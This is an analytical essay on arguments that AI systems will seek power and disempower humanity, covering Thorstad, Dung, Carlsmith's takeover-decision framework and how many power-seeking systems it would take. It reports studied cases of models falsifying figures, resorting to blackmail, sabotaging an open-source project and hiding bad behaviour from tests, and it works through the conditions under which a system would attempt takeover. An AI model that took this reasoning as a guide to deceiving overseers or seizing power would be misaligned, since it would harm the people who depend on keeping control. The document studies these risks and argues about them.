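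If any undesirable goal counts, line 1 is very likely and line 2 is hard to believe. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals aren't quite what we would want, but nobody expects it to overthrow governments for the sake of tea. He therefore suggests two stronger senses of misalignment that would make line 2 more believable:

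- **Catastrophic underweighting:** the system assigns significantly less disvalue than it should to some types of human disempowerment.
- **Rapid swamping:** the system values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it could outweigh the disvalue of human disempowerment.

Suppose an AI system that develops cancer treatments has two plans. It can work with doctors and make 60 units of progress, or it can disempower humanity by taking control of the world's laboratories, hospitals and governments, and make 100. Assume that either plan would work. The system scores each plan by the value of its progress minus the disvalue, if any, of disempowering humanity.

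| The system's values | One unit of progress | Human disempowerment | Working with doctors | Taking control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 1 | −1,000 | 60 | −900 |
| Slightly wrong | 1.1 | −900 | 66 | −790 |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 1 | −20 | 60 | 80 |
| Rapid swamping | 30 | −1,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Taking control produces 40 extra units of progress, so the system does it only if human disempowerment matters less to it than 40 units. If the system had desirable values, disempowerment would matter as much to it as 1,000 units of progress. Its values therefore have to be wrong by a factor of more than 25 before it takes control, and errors of 10% in each direction don't change its decision.

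Underweighting and swamping are the same fault in this example, because only the ratio between the two values affects the choice. They differ when the system cares about other things as well. A system that underweights only disempowerment would still refuse to falsify a clinical trial if it valued honesty properly, whereas one that overvalues progress might sacrifice honesty too, along with anything else that got in the way.

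A small error can still be dangerous if the stakes are large enough. Suppose the system overvalues each cup of green tea by a thousandth of a unit. This is harmless when it is planning a café menu. But if it adds up the value of every cup, and controlling the world would let it arrange a trillion extra cups, the error comes to a billion units and easily outweighs the 1,000-unit penalty for disempowerment. If the total value of tea levelled off at 5 units, no number of cups would outweigh that penalty.

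This helps to explain a disagreement about how bad misalignment has to be to cause catastrophe. Bales and colleagues warn that a very capable system whose motives "differ even slightly" from ours might be like a genie that grants wishes in disastrous ways. That is plausible for broadly-scoped goals, where there is always more value to gain, but much less plausible for goals that a system can largely satisfy with what it already has.

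### How training could produce dangerous goals

One reason to expect misaligned goals is that developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Real cases are much less dramatic. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

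The problem remains when humans judge the system's behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that people trained to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people giving the rewards. Ngo and colleagues expect such mistakes to become harder to avoid as tasks become more complex.

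A system can also learn the wrong goal from the right rewards, as the CoinRun agent did. Another agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it went on collecting more than it could use. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from incompetence, since the agent was very good at collecting keys. Making a system more capable usually fixes incompetence but can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. If a system uses one model to predict what will happen and another to judge how good it would be, better predictions will help it bring about outcomes that it wrongly judges to be good.

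Developers might also fail to notice a wrong goal. Carlsmith argues that a system may behave well only until its tests are over, and that punishment may just teach it to hide its bad behaviour. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which more training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct. Dung adds that developers normally fix alignment failures after seeing them, but won't be able to if the failure is a successful takeover.

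These are good reasons to expect some misalignment, but they don't show how severe it will be. The agent with the bucket didn't give human disempowerment too little weight in any interesting sense, since it had no concept of humanity. Ngo and colleagues partly fill this gap by arguing that systems may learn goals that apply far beyond the tasks used in training. As the tea example shows, a goal with a broad enough scope can turn a modest error into a reason for taking control. But this argument needs evidence about the scope of the goals AI systems learn, and collecting too many keys in a small game isn't much evidence that their scope is broad.

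### Dung's route from misalignment to takeover

Dung argues that by 2100:

1. People will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. They will build it.
3. Some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity.
5. It will succeed.

Dung defines a capable system as one that would succeed if it tried, so the fifth premise is almost true by definition. The third is true if even one developer fails at alignment, which is quite likely if many companies and states can build such systems and all of them have to succeed on the first try. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

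According to Dung, a system that optimises for a final goal will pursue an instrumental goal when it believes that it can achieve that goal, that doing so would be useful, and that it would have to give up fairly little. Disempowering humanity would stop people from interfering and would free up enormous resources. A system whose final goal is to make paperclips would give up only the paperclips it could have made with the same effort, and a very capable system might not need much effort.

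In the cancer example, this amounts to giving no weight to human disempowerment. That is right for a system that cares only about paperclips. But Dung says that the reasoning carries over to "virtually every other misaligned goal", and the definition of misalignment that supports the third premise also covers the system that is a little too fond of green tea, which might care a great deal about people keeping control of their future. So the third premise is easy to defend only in a weak sense of "misaligned", while the fourth requires a strong one.

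To close the gap, Dung would have to show that misaligned systems will usually give human control little or no weight. One of his reasons is that only a small fraction of all logically possible goals involve human wellbeing. But developers don't draw goals at random, as critics of Gallow's model pointed out, and they try hard to train systems that care about people. Dung's comparison with gorillas is more persuasive. Humans never had a final goal of reducing the number of gorillas, and many of us are fond of them, but we wanted space to live and took their habitat. Fairly ordinary human goals outweighed a weak concern for gorillas, which is what catastrophic underweighting would look like. The comparison is imperfect because nobody trained humans to look after gorillas.

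Dung also notes that terrorists or reckless people might deliberately build a system that tries to disempower humanity. This would make the fourth premise true without appeal to instrumental convergence. It wouldn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though, because that claim is about a wide range of intelligent agents, not a few systems built by such people.

### Thorstad's reply from moral understanding

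Thorstad replies that the frightening examples involve systems with a very primitive grasp of what people want. Developers who had to write a goal into a system as a simple formula could easily make a terrible mistake. Language models, however, show a good deal of moral understanding. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

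Thorstad accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree. But he thinks that as systems become more capable and encounter a wider range of situations, the possible errors become fewer and less likely, much as they do in humans. He also thinks no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to the severity that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

This is a good reply to Russell's story if the story is about a machine that misunderstands its instructions. GPT-4o's age doesn't matter much, since Thorstad's argument requires only minimal understanding and newer models presumably understand more. But the defenders he is answering mostly don't predict misunderstanding. Dung expects that very advanced AI might reason about morality better than humans, and be able to write papers on ethics, without being motivated to act on its conclusions. Ngo and colleagues point out that human feedback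 rewards models for appearing harmless and ethical, so a system with dangerous goals would also learn to give the right answers.

The refusal is therefore weak evidence. If, when asked to give everyone tumours, a safe system would refuse 99% of the time and a dangerous one that wanted our trust would refuse 95% of the time, then a refusal raises the odds that the system is safe by only about 4%. Thorstad himself makes a similar point about hidden goals when he writes that a system that wanted to disempower humans "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans".

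### What models judge right and what they do

A better test compares a model's moral judgements with its actions. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with 248 scenarios. In one of them, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct reliably chose to report the true figure when the researcher asked what Dana should do, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts when told that it was Dana.

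In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong. This happened less often in matching scenarios without the pressure. The model's judgements and actions aren't perfectly comparable, because it could reason before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter. When it thought about the stakes before acting, its choices were closer to its judgements.

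Reblitz-Richardson found such a gap in two of five models and no detectable gap in the other three. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same underlying network, didn't. This is encouraging because it suggests that better training can close the gap. The results were less encouraging in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Thinking about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule, so reflection may protect people only when following the rules would also protect them.

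Larger models have shown similar behaviour in more serious cases. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of a 2025 report by Lynch and colleagues, who tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Some models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when that was necessary for their goals, even though their reasoning showed they were aware of the ethical constraints. The researchers didn't know of any such cases in ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they act autonomously.

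In 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, running without its usual filters against misuse for hacking, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to get the code approved.

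Anthropic identified two faults in its models' behaviour in this and other incidents. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. This looks like a small-scale version of underweighting, since the model gave strangers' interests too little weight compared with finishing a security challenge. The other was biased reasoning, a tendency to dismiss evidence that the model was on the real internet.

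Neither of Thorstad's stronger senses covers the problem of biased reasoning. In the cancer example, suppose a system with desirable values convinces itself that there is only a 2% chance it is dealing with real people rather than a test, and that its progress on cancer counts either way. The expected disvalue of disempowering them falls from 1,000 to 20, and the system takes control just as it would if it had underweighted disempowerment.

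These findings seriously weaken the inference from moral understanding to good behaviour, but they don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. On Thorstad's scale, falsifying a waiting time or attacking a software project is closer to robbing a bank than to ruling the world. A model that would deceive a stranger to finish a task might still refuse to disempower humanity, as most bank robbers presumably would. According to The Record, AISI also said people should interpret its incident "with caution and nuance".

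An AI system that always acted on its moral judgement could still be unsafe. D'Alessandro treats moral behaviour and safe behaviour as separate aims for AI systems, although people often regard them as closely related. A system that sincerely believed it could prevent vast suffering by running the world might take control on moral grounds.

### Whether defenders need the strong claim

Thorstad is right that the argument from misalignment doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But people who worry about power-seeking may not have to defend that claim. Carlsmith writes in his abstract that agents with problematic objectives "would plausibly have instrumental incentives" to seek power over humans. Other considerations can outweigh an incentive, and "plausibly" is weaker than "likely". Carlsmith's later premises also concern only some deployed systems, and he assigns a separate probability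 to the step to full disempowerment.

Dung comes closer to the strong claim. He argues that most misaligned systems capable of disempowering humanity would have strong reasons to try, and that we should therefore expect them to. This is still narrower than a claim about intelligent agents in general, because it excludes systems that would fail if they tried. Dung also invites readers to use the argument to estimate a probability, so someone could find the fourth premise only 20% likely and still be alarmed.

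The danger could also come from specific goals rather than from goals in general. Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. If companies mostly built systems to increase their profits without limit, those systems might pursue power to a catastrophic degree even though most other intelligent agents wouldn't. Humanity would then be in danger even though Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was false.

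A defender could therefore rely on a weaker claim, that there is a serious chance that some deployed systems will pursue power so far that their success would disempower humanity. This keeps Thorstad's point about degree but drops the words "likely" and "a wide range". The systems could also meet the condition about degree together, even if none met it alone. Suppose a thousand AI-run companies each try to buy 0.1% of the world's farmland. One company's success would give it little power and hardly anyone would notice, but if all of them succeeded, humans would have no farmland left.

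## Power-seeking stated as a choice under risk

Whether an AI system would try to disempower humanity depends partly on how likely it is to succeed and what it could get by cooperating instead. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith moves from general claims about what most agents tend to do to the conditions under which a particular system would choose to seek power. He concedes in a footnote that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs such a system would face, and lists Garfinkel, Gallow and Thorstad among those who had pushed back on related points.

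Carlsmith focuses on the extreme case, an attempt to take over the world. The same conditions apply to milder behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or escaping from a developer's computers.

### What the system must be like

The framework is about systems that choose a plan partly because they expect it to lead to takeover. It assumes that they choose rationally and have a fairly accurate idea of their chances. Such a system has to meet four conditions as an agent:

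- It can make plans, compare them and carry them out.
- Planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their consequences.
- It sticks to its plans well enough to finish them, unlike many people who resolve to go to the gym every day.
- It considers takeover as an option.

A system might never consider takeover because it would think the idea so bad. Someone fetching you a coffee doesn't think about conquering the world first, and would reject the plan immediately if they did. But a system might also overlook a plan it would have liked, as a guiltless sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on the second kind, since our safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes. One reader, Tom Davidson, suggested giving systems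 low reward in training whenever they consider such plans, so that even very capable ones might not search for them.

The system must also care about causing some outcome in the world, and its concern must extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it. It can have other motives, and it needn't value the outcome for its own sake.

### What the system weighs up

A system that meets all these conditions could take over the world for a reason, but it may have better reasons not to. Carlsmith compares its best takeover plan with the best plan that doesn't involve takeover. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith illustrates the comparison with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Five things matter:

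- **Satisfaction:** how good the best alternative is. For the employee, this is how much she likes her job and salary.
- **Ambition:** how much she values what she would have if she succeeded, which is $10 million and a life abroad under a false name.
- **Inhibition:** how much she dislikes what she would have to do on the way, such as lying and stealing.
- **Chance of success:** she thinks it is about 50%.
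- **Aversion to failure:** how much she wants to avoid the cases where the hack doesn't work or the police catch her.

Whether you want power depends on the kind of success actually available. You might be glad to receive a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but that gives you no reason to want one you would first have to destroy with nuclear weapons.

Let S be the value of success, F the value of failure and C the value of the best cooperative option. If the chance of success is p and the agent doesn't mind the means, the attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F. To simplify this, we can rescale the values so that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The cooperative option is then worth

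b = (C − F)/(S − F),

and the agent makes the attempt only if p > b. If the employee values success at 90, her present life at 60 and failure at −10, then b = 70/100 = 0.7. A 50% chance isn't good enough, even if she has no scruples about stealing.

If the agent dislikes using forbidden means, we can subtract a penalty c from the value of the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. (Carlsmith counts this inhibition only when the attempt succeeds, but the value of failure can include the same dislike.) The attempt is then worth p − c, so the agent makes it only if p > b + c.

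| Value of cooperating, b | Chance of success needed with no penalty | With a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 10% | more than 30% |
| 0.5 | more than 50% | more than 70% |
| 0.9 | more than 90% | no chance is high enough |

The same penalty deters a contented system much more than a desperate one. In the last row, even guaranteed success is worth only 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than cooperating. In the first row, the system will still lie and hack to attempt a takeover that has a 35% chance of working.

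A fixed penalty is also too simple for most agents with scruples. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, but he says he may bend his scruples from time to time. For an agent like that, the penalty c is small for a minor lie and enormous for disempowering humanity.

### Easily satisfied goals and good offers

In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a system whose goal is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, so b is 0.999. Suppose also that controlling the world would make it certain, and that a failed takeover would mean losing the paperclip. If the risk of failure is 1%, attempting a takeover gives the system only a 99% chance of achieving its goal, so it should not try. If the risk is one in 10,000, the attempt gives it a 99.99% chance, so it should try.

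An easily satisfied goal therefore raises b but doesn't necessarily make a system safe. It protects us as long as the risk of attempting takeover outweighs the tiny improvement the system could gain.

How much an offer from humans raises b also depends on the system's goal. Suppose we offer a system 1% of the resources it could get by taking over. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the offer is worth 0.01 to it. If that 1% would give it nearly everything it can use, the same offer might be worth 0.9.

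The system also has to believe us. Suppose it has b = 0.1 and a 25% chance of taking over. An offer that raised b to 0.3 would be enough to stop it if it trusted us. But if it thinks we are only 50% likely to keep our promise, and expects to be back at 0.1 if we don't, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, so it should still attempt a takeover. A system that expects us to erase its goals tomorrow might have a b close to 0, and then almost any chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt.

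Making failure worse also raises b. If a longer prison sentence lowered the employee's value for failure from −10 to −110, her b would rise from 0.7 to 0.85. Carlsmith warns that we should be very careful about threatening AI systems in this way, for ethical and practical reasons. He also thinks we may have moral reasons to improve their alternatives.

### The assumption that takeover is easy

Carlsmith uses the framework to restate what he regards as the classic argument for AI catastrophe, which he finds in Bostrom's book and in much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing:

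1. We will build AI systems that meet the conditions on agency and goals.
2. Some of them will be able to take over the world very easily, by a very wide variety of methods.
3. Most such systems will see at least some advantage in having taken over, compared with their best alternative.
4. With so many methods available, they will find one that their inhibitions allow.
5. Failure will be so unlikely that they can ignore it.
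6. So they will choose to take over.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. If takeover is nearly certain to succeed, p is close to 1, and if the system can find a method it doesn't object to, c is close to 0. When both hold, the system attempts a takeover whenever b is even slightly below 1, so a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough. The claim that power is a bit useful for most goals implies little about ordinary agents, but it becomes frightening when a system can take power with almost no risk of failure and by means it doesn't object to.

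If takeover is easy, a system has little reason to worry about failure, but it may still have inhibitions about the means. It might refuse to take a single, perfectly reliable route that involved killing people. Having many routes makes it easier to find one that avoids those inhibitions. Carlsmith expects ease and variety usually to go together, since a system that can overcome many obstacles will probably have many routes.

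A very clever system might get round its inhibitions. If we train it never to lie, it may find a way to mislead us that it doesn't count as lying. Carlsmith thinks this may be less of a problem than it sounds if we can control inhibitions well. Developers could then rule out manipulation, hacking, takeover itself and anything else we wouldn't approve of, which would block most routes to takeover.

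The third step doesn't follow from the first two either, because a system may care about several things. Suppose you want to spend the next week with your family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make you surer of the paperclip but would require a month away from home. You would probably stay with your family and accept a little uncertainty about the paperclip. A powerful enough system could take over the world without leaving home, but assuming that much power makes the second step even more demanding.

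Counting possible sets of motives doesn't settle the matter either. Carlsmith credits Garfinkel with observing that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, and considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI system's motives nearly as well as carmakers select arrangements of parts.

If we drop the second step and give the system a 60% chance of success, we have to know much more about it. A system with b = 0.5 and no inhibitions would make the attempt, but one with b = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2 wouldn't, although both might value power equally. In reply to a comment, Carlsmith conceded that he doesn't "currently think there's a very clean argument" for expecting problematic power-seeking from systems that can't take over easily by many routes. Instead, there is mostly a list of difficulties, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

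It is less of a concession if easy takeover is likely. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do argue that a superintelligent system would be able to take over, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Tarsney, too, keeps the danger from a superhuman system that wants power separate from the claim that AI systems will want it, and suggests that such a system would probably succeed. (Tarsney's prediction about nearly absolute power depends on the same assumption.)

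### When Carlsmith thinks we should worry

By 2025, Carlsmith thought existing AI agents met many of the conditions on agency and goals, at least weakly. He expects future ones to meet them or come close, because companies want AI systems that can design experiments or run a business. The time horizon is harder to judge. Few customers want a system that tries to make as much money as possible over all time, and many useful tasks are short. But some tasks, such as helping a company grow, take years. A system might also develop a longer horizon than its designers intended, for example by learning to prevent harm even in the distant future.

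Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear whether the incentives will favour power-seeking, even for superintelligent systems. The classic argument relies on what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have this advantage if AI progress were very fast. But by then developers would already have slightly weaker AI systems, which could have spent a long time improving security and could help monitor the new agent. Rival projects might also not be far behind.

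Carlsmith describes a broader danger, global vulnerability, which seems to him harder to avoid. Humanity is globally vulnerable if it stays in power only because people succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, or because the systems choose not to use their chances to take power. He thinks we are probably on course for this. The systems still might not try to take power, since training might leave them uninterested in a 1% chance of ruling the world that required a lot of lying, stealing and murder.

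Developers can reduce the danger by changing a system's options or its motives. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success, values cooperation at 0.5 and has no inhibitions. Better security that cut its chance to 65% wouldn't stop it. Neither would an inhibition with a penalty of 0.2, which would raise the chance it needs to 70%. Both together would stop it, because its chance would then be lower than the chance it needs. Carlsmith compares this to preventing crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks researchers have paid too much attention to the extremes, in which a system is either safe with any amount of power or unable to do harm whatever it wants.

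Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) applies similar reasoning to the case for pessimism in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that alien or slightly flawed motives would be dangerous in a system that pursued long-term outcomes extremely hard. But he doesn't think we need to build systems like that, and he is less worried about systems of intermediate capability.

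### Objections from readers

Some readers thought Carlsmith was too optimistic about the cooperative option. RobertM, commenting on the 2024 essay, guessed that the systems would place almost no value on it, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and we wouldn't be able to credibly promise them a share in the future. If that is right, the first row of the table applies, and even modest chances of success are dangerous. The guess is more convincing for a system that wants all the matter it can reach than for one that wants to finish a task and can do so with our help.

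RobertM also expected that if we tried to make apparently harmless plans the best option for such systems, they would find plans that looked harmless but shifted the balance of power in their favour. Treating the choice as one between attempting takeover and cooperating therefore overlooks that a system can cooperate now and attempt takeover later. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of taking over today, and permanent cooperation is worth 0.5 to it. If it expects its chance to be 90% next year and loses little by waiting, cooperating for now is worth about 0.9, so until then it will behave just like a system that is content to cooperate permanently.

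Matthew Barnett, another reader, argued much as Bales does that an AI system could have reason to trade rather than use force. A system that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips, without the costs and risks of a war. Daniel Kokotajlo took Barnett to be denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett replied that takeover could be easy and still leave the system with one paperclip fewer than compromise would, and that as takeover gets easier, its benefits relative to compromise may shrink.

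The logic of that reply is sound. If cooperating is worth at least as much as a successful takeover, b is at least 1, and no chance of success is high enough to make attempting a takeover the better choice. Goldstein's model of war gives one reason to expect cooperation to be worth that much, although peace in that model can leave humans with very little.

Kokotajlo similarly argued that AI systems might spread an ideology so powerful that people would willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy, or might get permission to build self-replicating factories on the sea floor whose waste heat would boil the oceans. Barnett regarded the factory case as violent and unlawful, but conceded that his argument didn't address a peaceful takeover in which we voluntarily handed over control. So b can be high because humans have made a system a fair offer or because the system can get nearly everything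 by legal means, and only the first is much reason for reassurance.

A commenter on the 2025 essay objected that the first systems of this kind could be dangerous without disobeying anyone, because companies and armies will use them in their existing struggles. This is a serious possibility, but it isn't misaligned power-seeking.

### A premise that leaves the facts open

Carlsmith's version is a single conditional, that a system will attempt a takeover if it meets the conditions on agency and goals and p is greater than b + c. This is very plausible, but only because a rational agent takes the option it values most. Like the definition of power as a cost-free ability to pursue one's ends, which Gallow found true but uninteresting, it does not predict what AI systems will do. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain and people who think the worry is absurd can both accept it.

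The conditional does rule out inferring that a system will seek power merely because power would be useful to it. *Misalignment or misuse?*, for example, infers that misaligned AGI would have a strong incentive to disempower humanity because doing so would be useful for many goals. But usefulness shows only that b is less than 1. If b is 0.9, a system with an 80% chance of success has a stronger reason not to try for power, even though it has a reason to want it.

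The framework also identifies things that researchers can investigate. In the experiment with office shortcuts, models broke the rules far more often when the researchers made the official procedure impossible, as the framework would predict, because blocking the procedure lowers the value of cooperating. Smaller gains in power have their own thresholds. Suppose a system values its present position at 50, a successful takeover at 55 and a failed one at 0. It needs a chance of more than about 91% to attempt a takeover. If secretly taking some extra computing time is worth 52 if it works and 49 if it doesn't, a chance of just over a third is enough. A system that would never risk a takeover might therefore seek small amounts of power all the time.

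To turn the conditional into a forecast, we have to add the facts it leaves open. Suppose p is equally likely to be 5%, 40% or 95%, b is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the two are independent, and the system has no inhibitions. The system then makes the attempt in four of the nine combinations, and the probability of a successful takeover is about 36%. If we rule out the 95% case and keep the other two equally likely, that probability falls to about 7%. The conditional is equally true in both calculations, and the forecasts differ almost entirely because the second excludes the possibility that takeover is easy.

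## How many AI systems must seek power

We can use Carlsmith's conditional to work out whether a particular AI system would attempt a takeover, but not how many such systems there will be. The main arguments for catastrophe differ widely on that number.

### Five claims about number

- **Typical systems** seek power. If you picked one at random, it would probably do so.
- **A wide range of systems** seek power. Systems with many different goals and designs do so, though they may still be a minority.
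- **Some systems** seek power. At least a few of those in use do so.
- **At least one system** seeks power.
- **Several systems together** seek enough power to threaten us, even if none of them seeks that much alone. They may or may not be cooperating.

Bostrom's thesis is about "many intelligent agents", and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim Thorstad thinks the argument needs, is about "a wide range" of them. Tarsney's formal results are about typical agents, in the sense that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose certain kinds of power. But when assessing the danger, Tarsney considers a single system, and says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Carlsmith needs only some deployed systems to seek power, and counts the total damage they do and the total power they gain.

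Bostrom, Thorstad and Tarsney describe possible agents, while Carlsmith describes systems that people will deploy. People might build no power-seeking systems even if most possible agents seek power, and they might build a few even if hardly any possible agents do. Inferring one claim from the other therefore requires a premise about which systems people will build.

### One chance in a thousand

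Suppose people deploy 1,000 AI systems, and each has a 0.1% chance of seeking power on a dangerous scale. Typical systems then don't seek power. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that all 1,000 systems are copies of one model, and that 0.1% is the chance that training gave this model dangerous goals. The chance that any system seeks power is then only 0.1%, but if one does, they all do. The average number of power-seeking systems is one, just as it is when the systems are independent, but independent systems are likely to include at least one that seeks power and unlikely to include more than a few.

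| Different models | Copies of each | Chance that at least one system seeks power | Systems seeking power for each dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The lower rows seem closer to how companies use AI. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so it makes sense to train a few models and run many copies. But copies don't always behave alike, because companies adapt them to different tasks and users give them different inputs. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that a copy meets a rare situation in which it would seek power, and copies meet such situations independently, then 1,000 copies are like 1,000 independent systems, and the probability is again 63%.

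Different models can also share a fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard training method is flawed. If it is, each system has an independent 1% chance of seeking power, and if it isn't, no system does. Each system's overall chance is still 0.1%. With 1,000 systems, a flawed method would produce about ten that seek power on average, and almost certainly at least one, so the overall probability of at least one is about 10%. Carlsmith gives the difficulty of alignment as one such shared factor. If alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy for everyone.

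The claim that some AI systems seek power is easier to defend than the claim that typical ones do, but how much easier depends on how much the systems differ. If they are all copies of one model and always behave alike, the two claims are equally hard to defend, because either every system seeks power or none does.

### Why counting isn't enough

It isn't clear how to count AI systems. Bales notes that we could treat many running instances of a model as many systems or as one. If a model is talking to a million people at once, we could count one system or a million, but the choice doesn't affect humanity's prospects.

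The claim that at least one system will seek power also becomes almost certain if we assume there are enough systems. If each of ten million independent systems has a one-in-a-million chance of seeking power, the probability that at least one does is over 99.99%. But it is just as certain that at least one person would like to rule the world. Thousands of people probably would, and most never come close because they lack the means and other people would stop them.

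*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a rational AI system attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success, so weak power-seeking systems may never try. One power-seeking system that runs a third of the world's computers could be far more dangerous than a thousand that each manage one person's calendar. Knowing how many systems seek power is therefore less useful than knowing what share of the world's AI capability belongs to them and who would oppose them.

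Bales considers another argument from numbers, which is that if there are enough AI systems, some will probably fall in the Goldilocks zone, where they are strong enough to control humans but still have something to gain from doing so. Bales replies that the most capable systems, rather than those in the zone, might determine what happens to humans. Systems in the zone might also prefer other AI systems to humans as workers.

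### When one system is enough

One power-seeking system would be enough for catastrophe if it had a decisive lead. Tarsney's remark is about the first superintelligent agent, which might have such a lead. A 50% chance that this agent will seek power is alarming.

If only the leading system can take over, the existence of many others doesn't strengthen the argument. If each of 1,000 independent systems has a 0.1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one does is 63%, but the chance that the leader does is still 0.1%. Ten different leaders over the years would raise this only to about 1%. An argument that relies on the number of systems to make power-seeking likely, and on one system's decisive lead to make it dangerous, combines two different situations. The leader is a serious threat only if its own chance of seeking power is high, and the argument must give a reason to think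 so.

The 63% applies in full only if nearly any of the systems could succeed, for example because attack is much easier than defence. Suppose a system can try 30 ways of shutting down the electricity supply and needs only one to work. If defenders have a 98% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%.

An attacker that shuts down the electricity supply doesn't gain power by doing so, and may shut itself down too. To disempower humans by destruction alone, a system would have to survive destruction that humans could not. Carlsmith argues that this might be possible because biological weapons wouldn't harm an AI system directly, the system could keep copies of itself in many places, and people might not know where to retaliate. Humans have advantages too, since we designed most of the world's infrastructure for our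 own use.

A single system that seeks power could also lead others to do so. Carlsmith suggests that misaligned systems might behave well long after people deploy them because seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. If other systems then disrupted civilisation badly enough, the risk might become worth taking.

In a group of 100 such systems, each could wait for a different number of others to try to take power before trying itself. One tries whatever the others do, another tries once one system has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for the other 99. As soon as the first system tries, all 100 end up trying. But if the system that was waiting for one other waited for two instead, the first would try and no others would join it. Humanity could therefore face 100 opponents or just one, even though only one system is willing to go first in either case.

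AI systems that don't seek power may do nothing to stop those that do. A well-behaved system that keeps a company's accounts, for example, won't defend anybody unless someone has given it that job and the means to do it. So even if 999 of 1,000 systems don't seek power, there may be far fewer than 999 defenders.

### Defence by other AI systems

A few power-seeking systems may not be enough to cause a catastrophe if many other capable systems help humans stay in control. Carlsmith expects the world to be much better at detecting and stopping dangerous AI behaviour by the time AI systems can take over, partly because other AI systems will help. Some of these other systems needn't be agents, and others might have goals limited to their current task. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that it isn't clear how big an advantage a superintelligent system would have over large numbers of fast, easily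 copied systems that were only somewhat better than humans.

Bales suggests that systems that care about human flourishing might set up institutions to limit what other systems could do to us. Even systems that don't care about us might oppose a takeover by a rival, because it would be bad for their own goals.

A balance of power among AI systems protects humans only if enough of the power belongs to humans or to systems that work for them. Suppose ten AI-run companies own most of the world's land and factories. Each wants the whole market, and the other nine keep it from growing. None of them rules the world, but humans may still own almost nothing. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and they controlled most economic and technological growth.

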